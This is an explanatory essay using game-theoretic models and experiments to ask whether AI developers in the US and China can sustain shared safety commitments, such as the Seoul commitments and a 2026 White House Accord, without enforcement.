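# Whether many different AI developers can agree on shared safety commitments without enforcement

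## What would have to be agreed, and by whom?

An AI safety commitment is a promise by a developer or a state to take or avoid specified actions to reduce risk from AI. Companies and governments have made several sets of these commitments since 2023. Sixteen companies signed one at Seoul in 2024, and six US companies signed another, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September 2026. Neither includes enforcement, which here means penalties, such as fines or the loss of a licence, that an authority imposes on companies that break their commitments. Bad press and lost customers do not count as enforcement because no authority imposes them.

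Developers reach an agreement when they settle on a text and sign it. The agreement is deep if it requires much more than they would do anyway, and broad if many of them join. They keep it if they do what it requires. Signing doesn't guarantee that an agreement is deep or that developers will keep it. The Accord's signatories have reached an agreement, but it is too early to say whether they keep it, because they gave themselves until December 31, 2026 to hire an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

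### The parties

Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the most capable level. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Several of these, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, make open-weight models, which means they publish the weights (the trained numbers that make a model work) so that anyone can download, alter and run the model. There are also many smaller firms. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), an opinion column, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China alone. Governments are also parties, since they sponsor the companies' pledges and sign declarations of their own, and they are the only parties that could become enforcers.

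These parties have reached different levels of capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. It also finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford's AI Index. This need not conflict with Epoch AI's seven-month figure, because the index measures performance rather than time, and a small difference in performance can take months to close.

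The size of the US lead over China limits what leading US companies will promise. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of development, but added that US companies could slow down only by as much as they lead China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. If nobody can say how large a lead is sufficient, a promise that depends on having one may never take effect.

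The companies also differ in resources and in how they make money. Qian puts DeepSeek's headcount at the end of 2025 at a twentieth of Anthropic's, and pay at Chinese laboratories at roughly an eighth of the American level. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models whose weights they keep private. DeepSeek and its peers, as NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* explains, became popular by offering models that users can run without paying for access. So Anthropic would give up almost nothing by promising to withhold a capable model's weights, while DeepSeek would give up much of what draws users to it.

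Opinion on the risk itself divides within countries as well as between them. Within nine hours of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed its direction. David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied that if the companies did not now slow down voluntarily, it would show that their call was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the leading firms. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, similarly attributes the calls to a desire for market dominance. According to The Korea Times, Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei, explained the lack of alarm in China differently, saying that Chinese developers may not yet be advanced enough to encounter the risks Americans talk about. Yet the Chinese government's own AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, of September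 2026, warns that AI shows a self-accelerating trend and could exceed human control.

That framework imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, which summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, adds that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. The White House Accord creates no new regulatory requirements either. A Chinese and an American developer that signed the same commitments would therefore be under different domestic rules, and neither government's latest document would require them to keep those commitments.

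### What they could promise

Safety commitments vary greatly in how much they burden a developer, and publishing a policy is the least burdensome. DeepSeek published one in December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the policy, which has three tiers. DeepSeek assigns each model to a tier separately for each area of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. It may release a model that falls below the strongest existing open-weight model. A model that matches or exceeds that one needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. At the top tier, where capabilities reach the global frontier, DeepSeek may not publish the weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. If DeepSeek stays some months behind the frontier, its models will seldom reach the top tier, and the strictest rule will restrict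 it little.

Testing before release takes staff and time, and it can produce results that a company would rather not have. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them, and only nine of those had the result available at or before launch. The count covers only published results, so the companies may also have tested in private. The study gave no comparable figure for American developers.

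A company that admits outside evaluators gives up some secrecy and some control over what others learn about its models. The Accord includes a commitment to do this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists an independent external auditor or evaluator among the Accord's four layers of control.

The most demanding commitment is to delay training or release. The Seoul signatories made this commitment on paper. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes a British minister as saying that they undertook to "not develop or deploy" models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, explains what a company that delays may lose to a rival that does not. The first company to market can secure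 scarce data, hardware and talent, and it can win customers who later find it hard to switch.

The same three researchers stress that companies have their own reasons to be careful. Customers pay more for safe products, and courts and regulators punish unsafe ones. But the researchers think these incentives are weaker in AI than in most industries, because buyers can hardly judge how safe a model is and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. A company can therefore lose money on a safeguard even when its total benefit to everyone exceeds its cost.

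### Ten developers and one safeguard

Suppose ten identical developers each decide whether to adopt a safeguard. Adopting it costs the adopter 3.5 units of money and gives each of the ten, including the adopter, a benefit worth 1 unit, because an accident at any one company would bring public distrust and hasty legislation on all of them. If *k* of the other nine adopt it, a developer gets *k* + 1 − 3.5, or *k* − 2.5, by adopting it too, and *k* by staying out.

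| Others who adopt | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |

A lone adopter loses 2.5. If all ten adopt, each gains 6.5. But if only nine adopt, the tenth gains 9 by staying out, while the nine gain 5.5 each. The tenth is free-riding, since it benefits from the others' safety commitments without adopting them. Staying out is better by 2.5 in every row of the table, so ten self-interested developers all stay out and gain nothing, although each could have gained 6.5 if all had adopted.

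A situation with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which police offer each of two prisoners a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Each prisoner does better by informing, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both end up worse off than if both had kept silent. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) treats ethical guidelines for AI as prisoner's dilemmas wherever they lack an enforcement mechanism, because nobody has an individual incentive to comply, though everyone would be best off if all did.

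Trust does not help here, because a developer that is certain the other nine will join still gains 2.5 by staying out. Enforcement would help by imposing a fine of more than 2.5. An agreement without enforcement has to offer each member something else worth at least as much.

If the safeguard cost only 0.8, each developer would adopt it without an agreement, because its own benefit would be 1. An agreement to adopt it would have ten members but no depth, because it wouldn't change what any of them did.

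Real developers differ from one another, and they seldom face a simple yes-or-no choice. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this about their own two-company version of the problem, and add that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement. They also point out that considering only a single round makes the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are, because companies that interact repeatedly can reward cooperation and retaliate against companies that don't cooperate.

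### When each would adopt if the others did

With one assumption changed, the safeguard still costs 3.5 but does no good unless all ten developers adopt it, because a single careless developer is enough to cause an accident that harms everyone. If all ten adopt it, each receives a benefit of 10, for a net gain of 6.5, as before. A developer that expects the other nine to adopt gains 6.5 by joining them and nothing by staying out, so it joins. If it expects even one to hold back, it stays out, because adopting would cost it 3.5 for no return.

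This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, in which either everybody adopts or nobody does. No developer gains by free-riding on the other nine, but developers who would all like to adopt may still fail to because they doubt each other.

A condition that Askell and colleagues give for two companies shows how much doubt about its rivals a developer can have and still rationally adopt. Cooperating is rational when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*, where *p* is the probability that the other side cooperates, *a* is the payoff when both sides cooperate, *b* the payoff from cooperating alone, *c* the payoff from holding out while the other side cooperates, and *d* the payoff when neither does. Here the other side is the nine rivals,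 and it counts as cooperating only if all nine adopt. In the assurance game *a* is 6.5, *b* is −3.5, and *c* and *d* are both zero, so a developer should adopt if it thinks the chance that all nine will adopt is above 35%. If the nine decide independently, each must be about 89% likely to adopt for the chance to be that high. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, no value of *p* satisfies the condition.

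According to the same paper, any change in payoffs or expectations that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. Which of the two games the developers are in therefore matters a good deal for an agreement without enforcement.

### What would make it one game or the other

An accident that hurts the whole industry makes the developers' situation more like the assurance game. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper by Askell and colleagues, gives the nuclear industry as an example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American nuclear operators created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that evaluates plants and shares the results among them. It is an imperfect precedent for commitments without enforcement, since Askell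 and colleagues note that the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions. Shared harm is also not enough to change the game, because the ten developers in the prisoner's dilemma share the harm of an accident too. The game changes only if a developer that holds out brings more harm on itself than it saves, which in the example means more than 3.5.

A prize for finishing first would give developers a reason to skip the safeguard. Suppose that in the assurance game, a developer that alone goes without the safeguard overtakes the other nine and wins a market worth 7 to it. Adopting would get it only 6.5, so it prefers to hold out. Every other developer can reason the same way, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The prize would be largest if progress came in sudden leaps that left rivals years behind, and the temptation to skip the safeguard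 grows when the front-runners are close together. But Askell and colleagues do not claim that such a prize exists. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, and some research finds that this is often the better position.

Developers may also simply do better by racing, a possibility that neither game covers. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Each gets 1 if both play safe and 2 if both play unsafe; if they differ, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Within a single round there is no dilemma, because both players do better if both play unsafe. The dilemma comes from the risk of losing everything, which grows with unsafe play. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe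 players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both therefore do better by playing safe together only if the probability of disaster when both play unsafe exceeds about 13%.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar dependence on risk in a model of two profit-seeking firms. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (a race). A safety threshold, representing such things as the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Profits therefore grow at α − β if the firms race side by side, and at *g*(α − β) if both keep exactly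 to the threshold. The pair is better off keeping to the threshold only if the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing is, is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), the growth they give up by not racing.

Two cutoffs in the level of hazard determine which patterns of behaviour are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from them. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, much as in the assurance game. Above the higher cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but always racing is not. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because if a firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag, the rival can build a larger lead before the firm responds.

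None of this settles which game real developers are in, because in each case the researchers chose the payoffs rather than measuring them. Other researchers have assigned the labels differently. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that the race to artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing raises the risk to the racer and makes its opponents more likely to race too. Askell and colleagues call it an open question whether AI development will produce a collective action problem at all, and that still seems right. The answer may also differ between developers. If the game depends on the hazard, a developer that shares Amodei's estimate of the danger and one that shares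 Xu's doubts can see the same draft agreement as different games.

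## Can an agreement hold when nobody enforces it?

An agreement is self-enforcing if each member prefers to keep it, given what the others would do if it left. Economists developed the theory of such agreements for environmental treaties, because no authority can force a sovereign state to sign one. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used one model to work out how many countries would sign, what the treaty would require and what non-members would do, all together. In a second model, countries face the same problem repeatedly and can renegotiate at any time. Both models indicate that when many countries share a resource, a treaty does little better than no treaty.

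Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, warned against applying the theory carelessly to companies, because companies that are legally allowed to cooperate can sign a contract and ask a court to enforce it. The Seoul commitments and the White House Accord are not contracts that a court can enforce, so developers that sign them are in much the same position as states.

### Who would join

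A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability).

The earlier example of ten developers shows how the tests work. Adopting the safeguard still costs a developer 3.5 and benefits each of the ten by 1, so without an agreement nobody adopts it. Suppose the developers first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then decide together whether to adopt the safeguard, choosing what is best for them as a group, and they keep their word. Outsiders decide alone, so they never adopt it.

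If *k* members adopt, each gets *k* − 3.5. This is positive only when *k* is greater than 3.5, which is the cost divided by the benefit. A group of three would therefore agree to do nothing, while a group of four or more would adopt.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get | An outsider that joined would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
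| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9 | – |

The agreement is stable only with four members. If one of the four left, the other three would stop adopting the safeguards, and the one that left would lose its payoff of 0.5. If an outsider joined the four, its payoff would drop from 4 to 1.5. An agreement of five is unstable because any member can leave and still benefit from the safeguards of the other four. (Groups smaller than three are also unstable, provided that a developer joins when it has nothing to lose.) Members stay because the agreement would collapse if one of them left, which is true only when the group is barely large enough to be worth having.

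The four members gain 2 in total and the six outsiders gain 24, which makes 26 of the 65 that all ten could have gained. Since an outsider gains eight times as much as a member, every developer would rather be an outsider. Barrett points out that if the parties decide one after another, the first to decide will stay out and leave the last to join. Here the first six developers could refuse, knowing that the remaining four would still find it worthwhile to adopt.

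### Why the broadest agreements may achieve least

A higher cost makes the stable coalition larger, because adoption then needs more members to be worthwhile. In the table, the benefit stays at 1 and only the cost changes.

| Cost of the safeguard | Stable number of members | Total gain | Gain if all ten adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
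| 7.5 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

If adopting has a cost of 9.5 for each member, all ten join, because even a group of nine would lose by adopting. But each member gains only 0.5, for a total of 5. Barrett found the same pattern in general, with all of the world's 200 or so countries able to sustain full cooperation only when the gains from it are small. The agreement of ten is deep, in that each member bears a cost of 9.5 to do something it would not otherwise do, but it leaves them hardly better off. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that an agreement achieves much.

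Barrett's own example is the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer, which nearly every country has joined. He argues that the gains from cooperating were small because the benefits of a ban so far exceeded its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The hard part was bringing in poorer countries and stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. The Protocol relied on trade sanctions against non-members to do both, so even this success involved penalties.

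The calculation assumes that members keep their promises, so it addresses who will join an agreement and what they will gain. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes had argued that states comply with treaties because of a norm of compliance, and that treaties rarely use sanctions. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states comply so often because they avoid agreements that demand much. Barrett deliberately assumed that the Chayeses were right about compliance and found that free-riding still kept most agreements small. He added that an agreement that deters members from leaving will also deter them from cheating, because a member that cheats can do no more harm to the others than one that leaves. If the free-riding result carries over to AI, developers keeping their promises would not be enough to produce a broad agreement with large gains.

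### Whether repeated dealing helps

Developers interact repeatedly, and Askell and colleagues thought that this improves the prospects for cooperation. Game theory supports them up to a point. If the parties care enough about the future, any number of them can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish whoever defects. The harshest such threat is a strategy called Grim, in which everybody cooperates until somebody defects, and then nobody ever cooperates again. A patient developer would not skip the safeguard, because it would get 9 once instead of 6.5, and then nothing in every later round.

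Barrett objects that the others might not carry out the threat. After a defection, each of the ten developers gets zero in every later round if they punish and 6.5 a round if they forgive. They can talk to each other, so they would agree to start again. A developer that foresees this has little reason to fear punishment. A self-enforcing agreement must therefore be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the parties would not jointly prefer to drop the punishment when the time came to impose it.

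A milder strategy, Getting-Even, can pass this test. Each party cooperates unless it has defected less often than some other party. A developer that skipped the safeguard for one round would then have to adopt it alone for one round before the others resumed. Each of the others would get 1 in that round, from the defector's safeguard, but 6.5 if they forgave the defector at once, so nine punishers would forgive.

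With only four developers, however, the three punishers would each get 1 by punishing and only 0.5 by resuming, so they would punish. In general, with the benefit set at 1, the threat is credible only if the number of parties is no larger than the cost plus 1. Here that is 4.5, so the limit is again four. Barrett proves that, under his assumptions, no other strategy can sustain full cooperation among more parties.

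Punishment fails in large groups because the punishers give up the benefit of one another's safeguards, and the more punishers there are, the more they give up. For example, nine developers would have to threaten to stop testing their models if the tenth stopped. If the nine think the tests are worth having, the tenth can expect them to continue. A penalty that fell only on the defector would avoid this problem, and Barrett notes that trade sanctions can sometimes sustain cooperation where the threat to withdraw a shared benefit cannot. His result concerns full cooperation by everybody, and he says little about whether a large group could sustain partial cooperation.

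### When large groups can hold together

Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, dispute this pessimism, arguing that it depends on an assumption about costs in earlier researchers' examples. In those examples, the parties choose how much effort to make, and each further unit of effort costs more than the last, by an amount that either stays constant or grows. Karp and Simon prove that with such costs, and benefits that rise in proportion to total effort, the stable coalition never has more than three members. If the amount is constant and there are ten parties, three join and achieve about 12% of the possible gain.

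But if the cost of cutting one more unit of emissions jumps and then levels off, a stable coalition can be any size. Karp and Simon illustrate this with electricity, where countries can replace coal with gas, a cheap partial remedy, or solar power, an expensive complete one.

The ten developers can be given a similar choice. Suppose each can adopt either the full safeguard, which costs 3.5 and gives everyone 1, or a light one, which costs 0.75 and gives everyone 0.7. No developer would adopt either if acting alone. If all ten join an agreement, they choose the full safeguard, because it gives each of them 6.5 and the light one gives 6.25. If one leaves, the other nine switch to the light safeguard, because it gives each of them 5.55 and the full one gives 5.5. The developer that left then gets 6.3, which is less than the 6.5 it would get by staying, so the agreement of ten holds and achieves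 the whole possible gain of 65.

The light safeguard matters because it gives the nine remaining developers a fallback they would want to use. A developer that leaves loses much of the safety the others provided, and the others don't have to act against their own interests for this to happen.

Karp and Simon stress that the result is fragile. If the light safeguard cost 0.85 instead of 0.75, the nine would prefer to keep the full safeguard, the leaver would get 9, and the agreement of ten would break up. In both versions, an agreement between two developers on the light safeguard is also stable, so the developers might not reach the better outcome. Karp and Simon also report that laboratory experiments moderately support the prediction of low participation in the simplest version of the game.

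An agreement among AI developers would have a better chance of holding if cheap safeguards provided much of the benefit and the next step up were far more expensive, with little in between. Running a standard set of tests and delaying a release for months seem to differ in roughly this way. If safeguards instead form a smooth scale, the remaining members would relax theirs only slightly after a departure, so a developer would lose little by leaving. But in the example, a difference of 0.1 in one cost decides the outcome, and nobody is likely to know developers' costs that precisely.

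### Races to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Unlike the environmental models, it includes a prize for arriving first. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

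Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* equals μ/(*en*). If that exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Safety is therefore lower when there are more teams or more enmity, and higher when capability matters more.

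The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

When ten teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability, halving the enmity between them lowers the risk from 80% to 60%. But adding teams does not always raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

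The teams in this model choose their level of safety once and make no agreement. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements only as one way to escape the outcome they describe. Their result shows how strong the incentive to cut corners could be, but leaves open whether teams would keep a promise despite it.

### Pledges with and without sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds safety pledges to a model of an AI development race. Pairs of players drawn from a population of 100 compete over many rounds for a large prize. Unsafe play costs nothing and advances a player 1.5 times as fast as safe play, but it risks losing everything. Players tend to copy those who do better, so successful strategies spread.

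With the paper's main settings and a 60% risk for a player that is always unsafe, two safe players average 51 each per round, and two unsafe players average 31 each. When an unsafe player faces a safe one, the unsafe player averages 61 and the safe player 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, both players do better if both are unsafe, and above it, safe play spreads on its own.

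Before each race the players may pledge to play safe, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. Han and colleagues follow five strategies:

| Pledges? | Conduct in the race | Punishes a pledge-breaker? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Safe if the other pledges too, otherwise unsafe | No |
| Yes | Safe if the other pledges too, otherwise unsafe | Yes |
| Yes | Always unsafe | No |
| No | Always safe | No |
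| No | Always unsafe | No |

Punishment slows both the pledge-breaker and the punisher. When it cuts the offender's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, the punisher becomes the faster of the two. Players who pledge, keep their word and punish then dominate the lower part of the dilemma range, and those who play safe without pledging dominate at higher risks. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, the punisher stops while the offender still moves forward. Safety is then less common, and some pledge-breakers can survive in the population. Punishment by an outside institution gives similar results, which are also weaker in the dilemma range when the punishment is less severe.

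Without sanctions, a pledge doesn't change the payoffs. A player that pledges and then cheats gets 61 against an honest partner, the same as if neither had pledged. The pledge also doesn't help honest players recognise each other, because cheats can make it too. In an earlier version of the model with neither pledges nor sanctions, the population mostly ignored safety throughout the dilemma range, and there is no reason to expect pledges alone to do better.

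The commitments in the paper's title are voluntary in that nobody has to make them, but anyone who does accepts a penalty for breaking them. The Seoul commitments and the Accord have no such penalty. Han and colleagues suggest damage to a violator's public reputation as one possible sanction, and legal contracts as a way to secure compliance. A loss of reputation would have to be severe to match the sanction in the model, which cuts a cheat's speed by two thirds.

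Their case for pledges over general punishment also depends on how they measure welfare. Punishing all unsafe play, whether or not the player had pledged, reduced it even at low risks, where they count it as beneficial innovation. Pledges avoid this because players who refuse to pledge go unpunished. But the payoffs include only the players' own gains and losses. If an accident also harmed the public, unsafe play would be beneficial over a smaller range of risks, and it would be harder to defend leaving players who refuse to pledge unpunished.

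### What developers can see of one another

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge of rivals makes disaster more likely. Models published in 2026 mostly suggest the opposite. The results differ because teams in the older model can respond to what they learn only by choosing how much safety to give up at the start. Knowledge of rivals can also sustain restraint when firms can watch each other and react.

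An agreement can hold without enforcement in Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, where each firm either races or keeps pace with a safety threshold. Both firms can keep to the threshold permanently if each expects any departure to set off a permanent race. Provided the hazard has a suitable upper limit, this threat works whenever each firm values permanent pacing at least as much as permanent racing. Barrett's objection applies here too, since both firms might prefer to overlook a small departure. But the model also supports a gentler response that does not require the firms to keep harming themselves. The firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, the leader waits if it has not gone too far, and the two then pace together again.

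The level of danger determines how much secrecy weakens the threat of a permanent race. At moderate levels, firms can sustain pacing only if they learn of each other's progress within a certain time. At high levels, they can sustain it however long the delay, because racing is a bad choice even for a firm that nobody is watching. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

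*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the paper's model, a firm that stops developing can never restart. Stopping ends the danger the firm creates, but the firm keeps earning from the technology it already has.

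If each firm sees immediately when another stops, and each knows the others are rational, then no firm will go beyond the point where it would stop even if it believed its rival would advance no further. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. The reasoning extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops leaves a smaller group with the same choice, until the last firm also prefers to stop. This is the most hopeful result in this literature for a large group without an enforcer, because it doesn't require penalties or promises.

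This result depends heavily on its assumptions. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain. The outcome also depends on trust when each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible. Better monitoring can do harm at these intermediate levels, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that information before stopping itself.

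*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. Real developers can't bind themselves this way. A company that announces a pause can end it the next month, and its rivals know this, so developers would need some other way to commit to stopping.

### Sharing the prize

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) compares the payoffs of finishing first and second. The leader pays an entry cost *I* and receives a share 1 − *S* of a prize *V*, while the follower receives the remaining share *S*. Safety research succeeds with probability π, and if it fails, both suffer a loss *D*. Being first is better than being second whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). But the leader expects a profit only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), which can be much higher.

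If the entry cost is 1, the loss is 10, safety research has an even chance of succeeding, and the follower's share is 20%, the two thresholds are about 3.3 and 15. With a prize worth 10, the leader expects to lose 2 and the follower 4. Each would rather lead than follow, so both have reason to hurry even though both expect a loss.

If they agreed beforehand that the follower would get 45%, the leader would expect to lose 3.25 and the follower 2.75, and neither would gain by getting there first. The paper proposes deals in which pairs of laboratories share intellectual property and the gains from joint work, and check each other's compliance instead of relying on a third party. It argues that having few laboratories makes violations easier to observe, but says each deal would still be costly to arrange and verify. The leader would also have to keep its promise to share the prize, which it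 will be most tempted to break once it has won.

### What the models leave out

Most models of the AI race have two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that the real race may include many private companies and smaller states, and that its players all learn about safety at the same fixed rate. Han and colleagues expect their conclusions to carry over to larger groups, but they leave pledges among many players to future work. This matters because an agreement is easiest to sustain between two players. Barrett's condition for credible punishment always holds for two parties but may fail for three. His own models allow for many parties, but the parties are identical and none of them can win a race.

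In Barrett's model, members also know exactly what they have promised and whether the others have done it. AI developers who promise to manage a risk adequately could honestly disagree about whether one of them has broken that promise, and punishing a developer by mistake could end an agreement that everyone was keeping. The number of parties in the model is also fixed, whereas a new AI developer can appear after the others have signed. If new developers can free-ride, an agreement that was stable among ten may not last among twelve.

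The way several models treat harm probably biases them against cooperation. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models play the companies in a race. The paper extends a two-company game to larger numbers but keeps the risk private, so a company's unsafe choices can wipe out only its own earnings. Fudenberg and Koh make disaster common to both firms, but they count only the profits it would end. They note that firms that cared about the wider losses would find it easier to hold back. A model cannot establish how much developers care about those losses, and a developer that cares a great deal may join an agreement even where staying out would have the higher payoff.

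## Do more members and bigger differences make agreement harder?

Barrett's models show how a large group can fail to cooperate even when its members are identical. AI developers also differ greatly, which could hinder an agreement among any number of them. Groups tend to become more varied as they grow, so the two obstacles often occur together, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

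### Olson's case against large groups

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, and that large groups fail more often than small ones. As a group grows, each member gets a smaller share of the benefit that its own effort produces. Any one member, or any few together, are also less likely to gain enough to justify undertaking the whole effort themselves. Organising is harder too, because there are more members to bring together and bargain with. In a very large group, nobody notices when one member stops contributing, so nobody responds. The frontier developers are a small group by that last standard, since their rivals would soon notice if one of them released a model it had promised to hold back.

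The point about shares holds only if a larger group leaves less for each member. In the earlier example, a safeguard costs its adopter 3.5 and is worth 1 to every developer, however many there are. If the number of developers rose from ten to twenty, a lone adopter would still lose 2.5, and four members would still make a stable agreement. But that agreement would achieve only 20% of the possible total net benefit (66 of 330), compared with 40% with ten developers. If each safeguard instead produced a fixed total benefit of 10, shared equally among all developers, each of the twenty would get 0.5. A lone adopter would then lose 3, and members would gain from an agreement only if at least eight joined.

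*The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people could contribute money to a common project. Larger groups cooperated at least as much as small ones when each person's benefit from a contribution stayed constant, but cooperation fell strongly when that benefit shrank as the group grew.

AI safety probably has some of both features. Public distrust after an accident could hurt each developer as much with fifty developers as with five. But if the danger comes from what all developers do together, each one contributes a smaller share of it when there are more of them, so its own safeguard protects it less.

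### Larger groups in the laboratory

Detemple and Kosfeld tested whether group size itself prevents agreement. They put 308 students into fixed groups of four, eight or twelve for 20 rounds. Each round, every student received 10 points and could contribute them to a common project, which multiplied them by 2.4 and divided the result equally among the whole group.

Before contributing, the students could form an agreement. Each said whether they were willing to commit all 10 points. Those who were willing then learned how many others were, and voted on whether to go ahead. If they all voted yes, the software took 10 points from each of them and charged each a fee of 1. Everyone else could still choose whether to contribute.

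A student earned 10 if nobody contributed and 23 if everybody joined. If half the group joined and the rest contributed nothing, members earned 11 and outsiders 22. These amounts were the same for every group size. A student who cared only about money therefore had no reason to behave differently in a larger group, but the results differed sharply between group sizes.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
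|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which an agreement formed | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Share of proposed agreements that included everyone | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Approval rate when everyone was included | 61% | 86% | 60% |
| Approval rate when at least three quarters, but not all, were included | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 points | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The larger groups were still willing to approve an agreement that included everyone, but they almost never had one to vote on. They usually rejected agreements that left a few people out, because about a fifth of students always voted against these and a single vote against was enough to block one. Rejection was also less likely to persuade people who had stayed out of the larger groups' agreements to join. In the next round, 28% of them offered to join, compared with 45% in groups of four.

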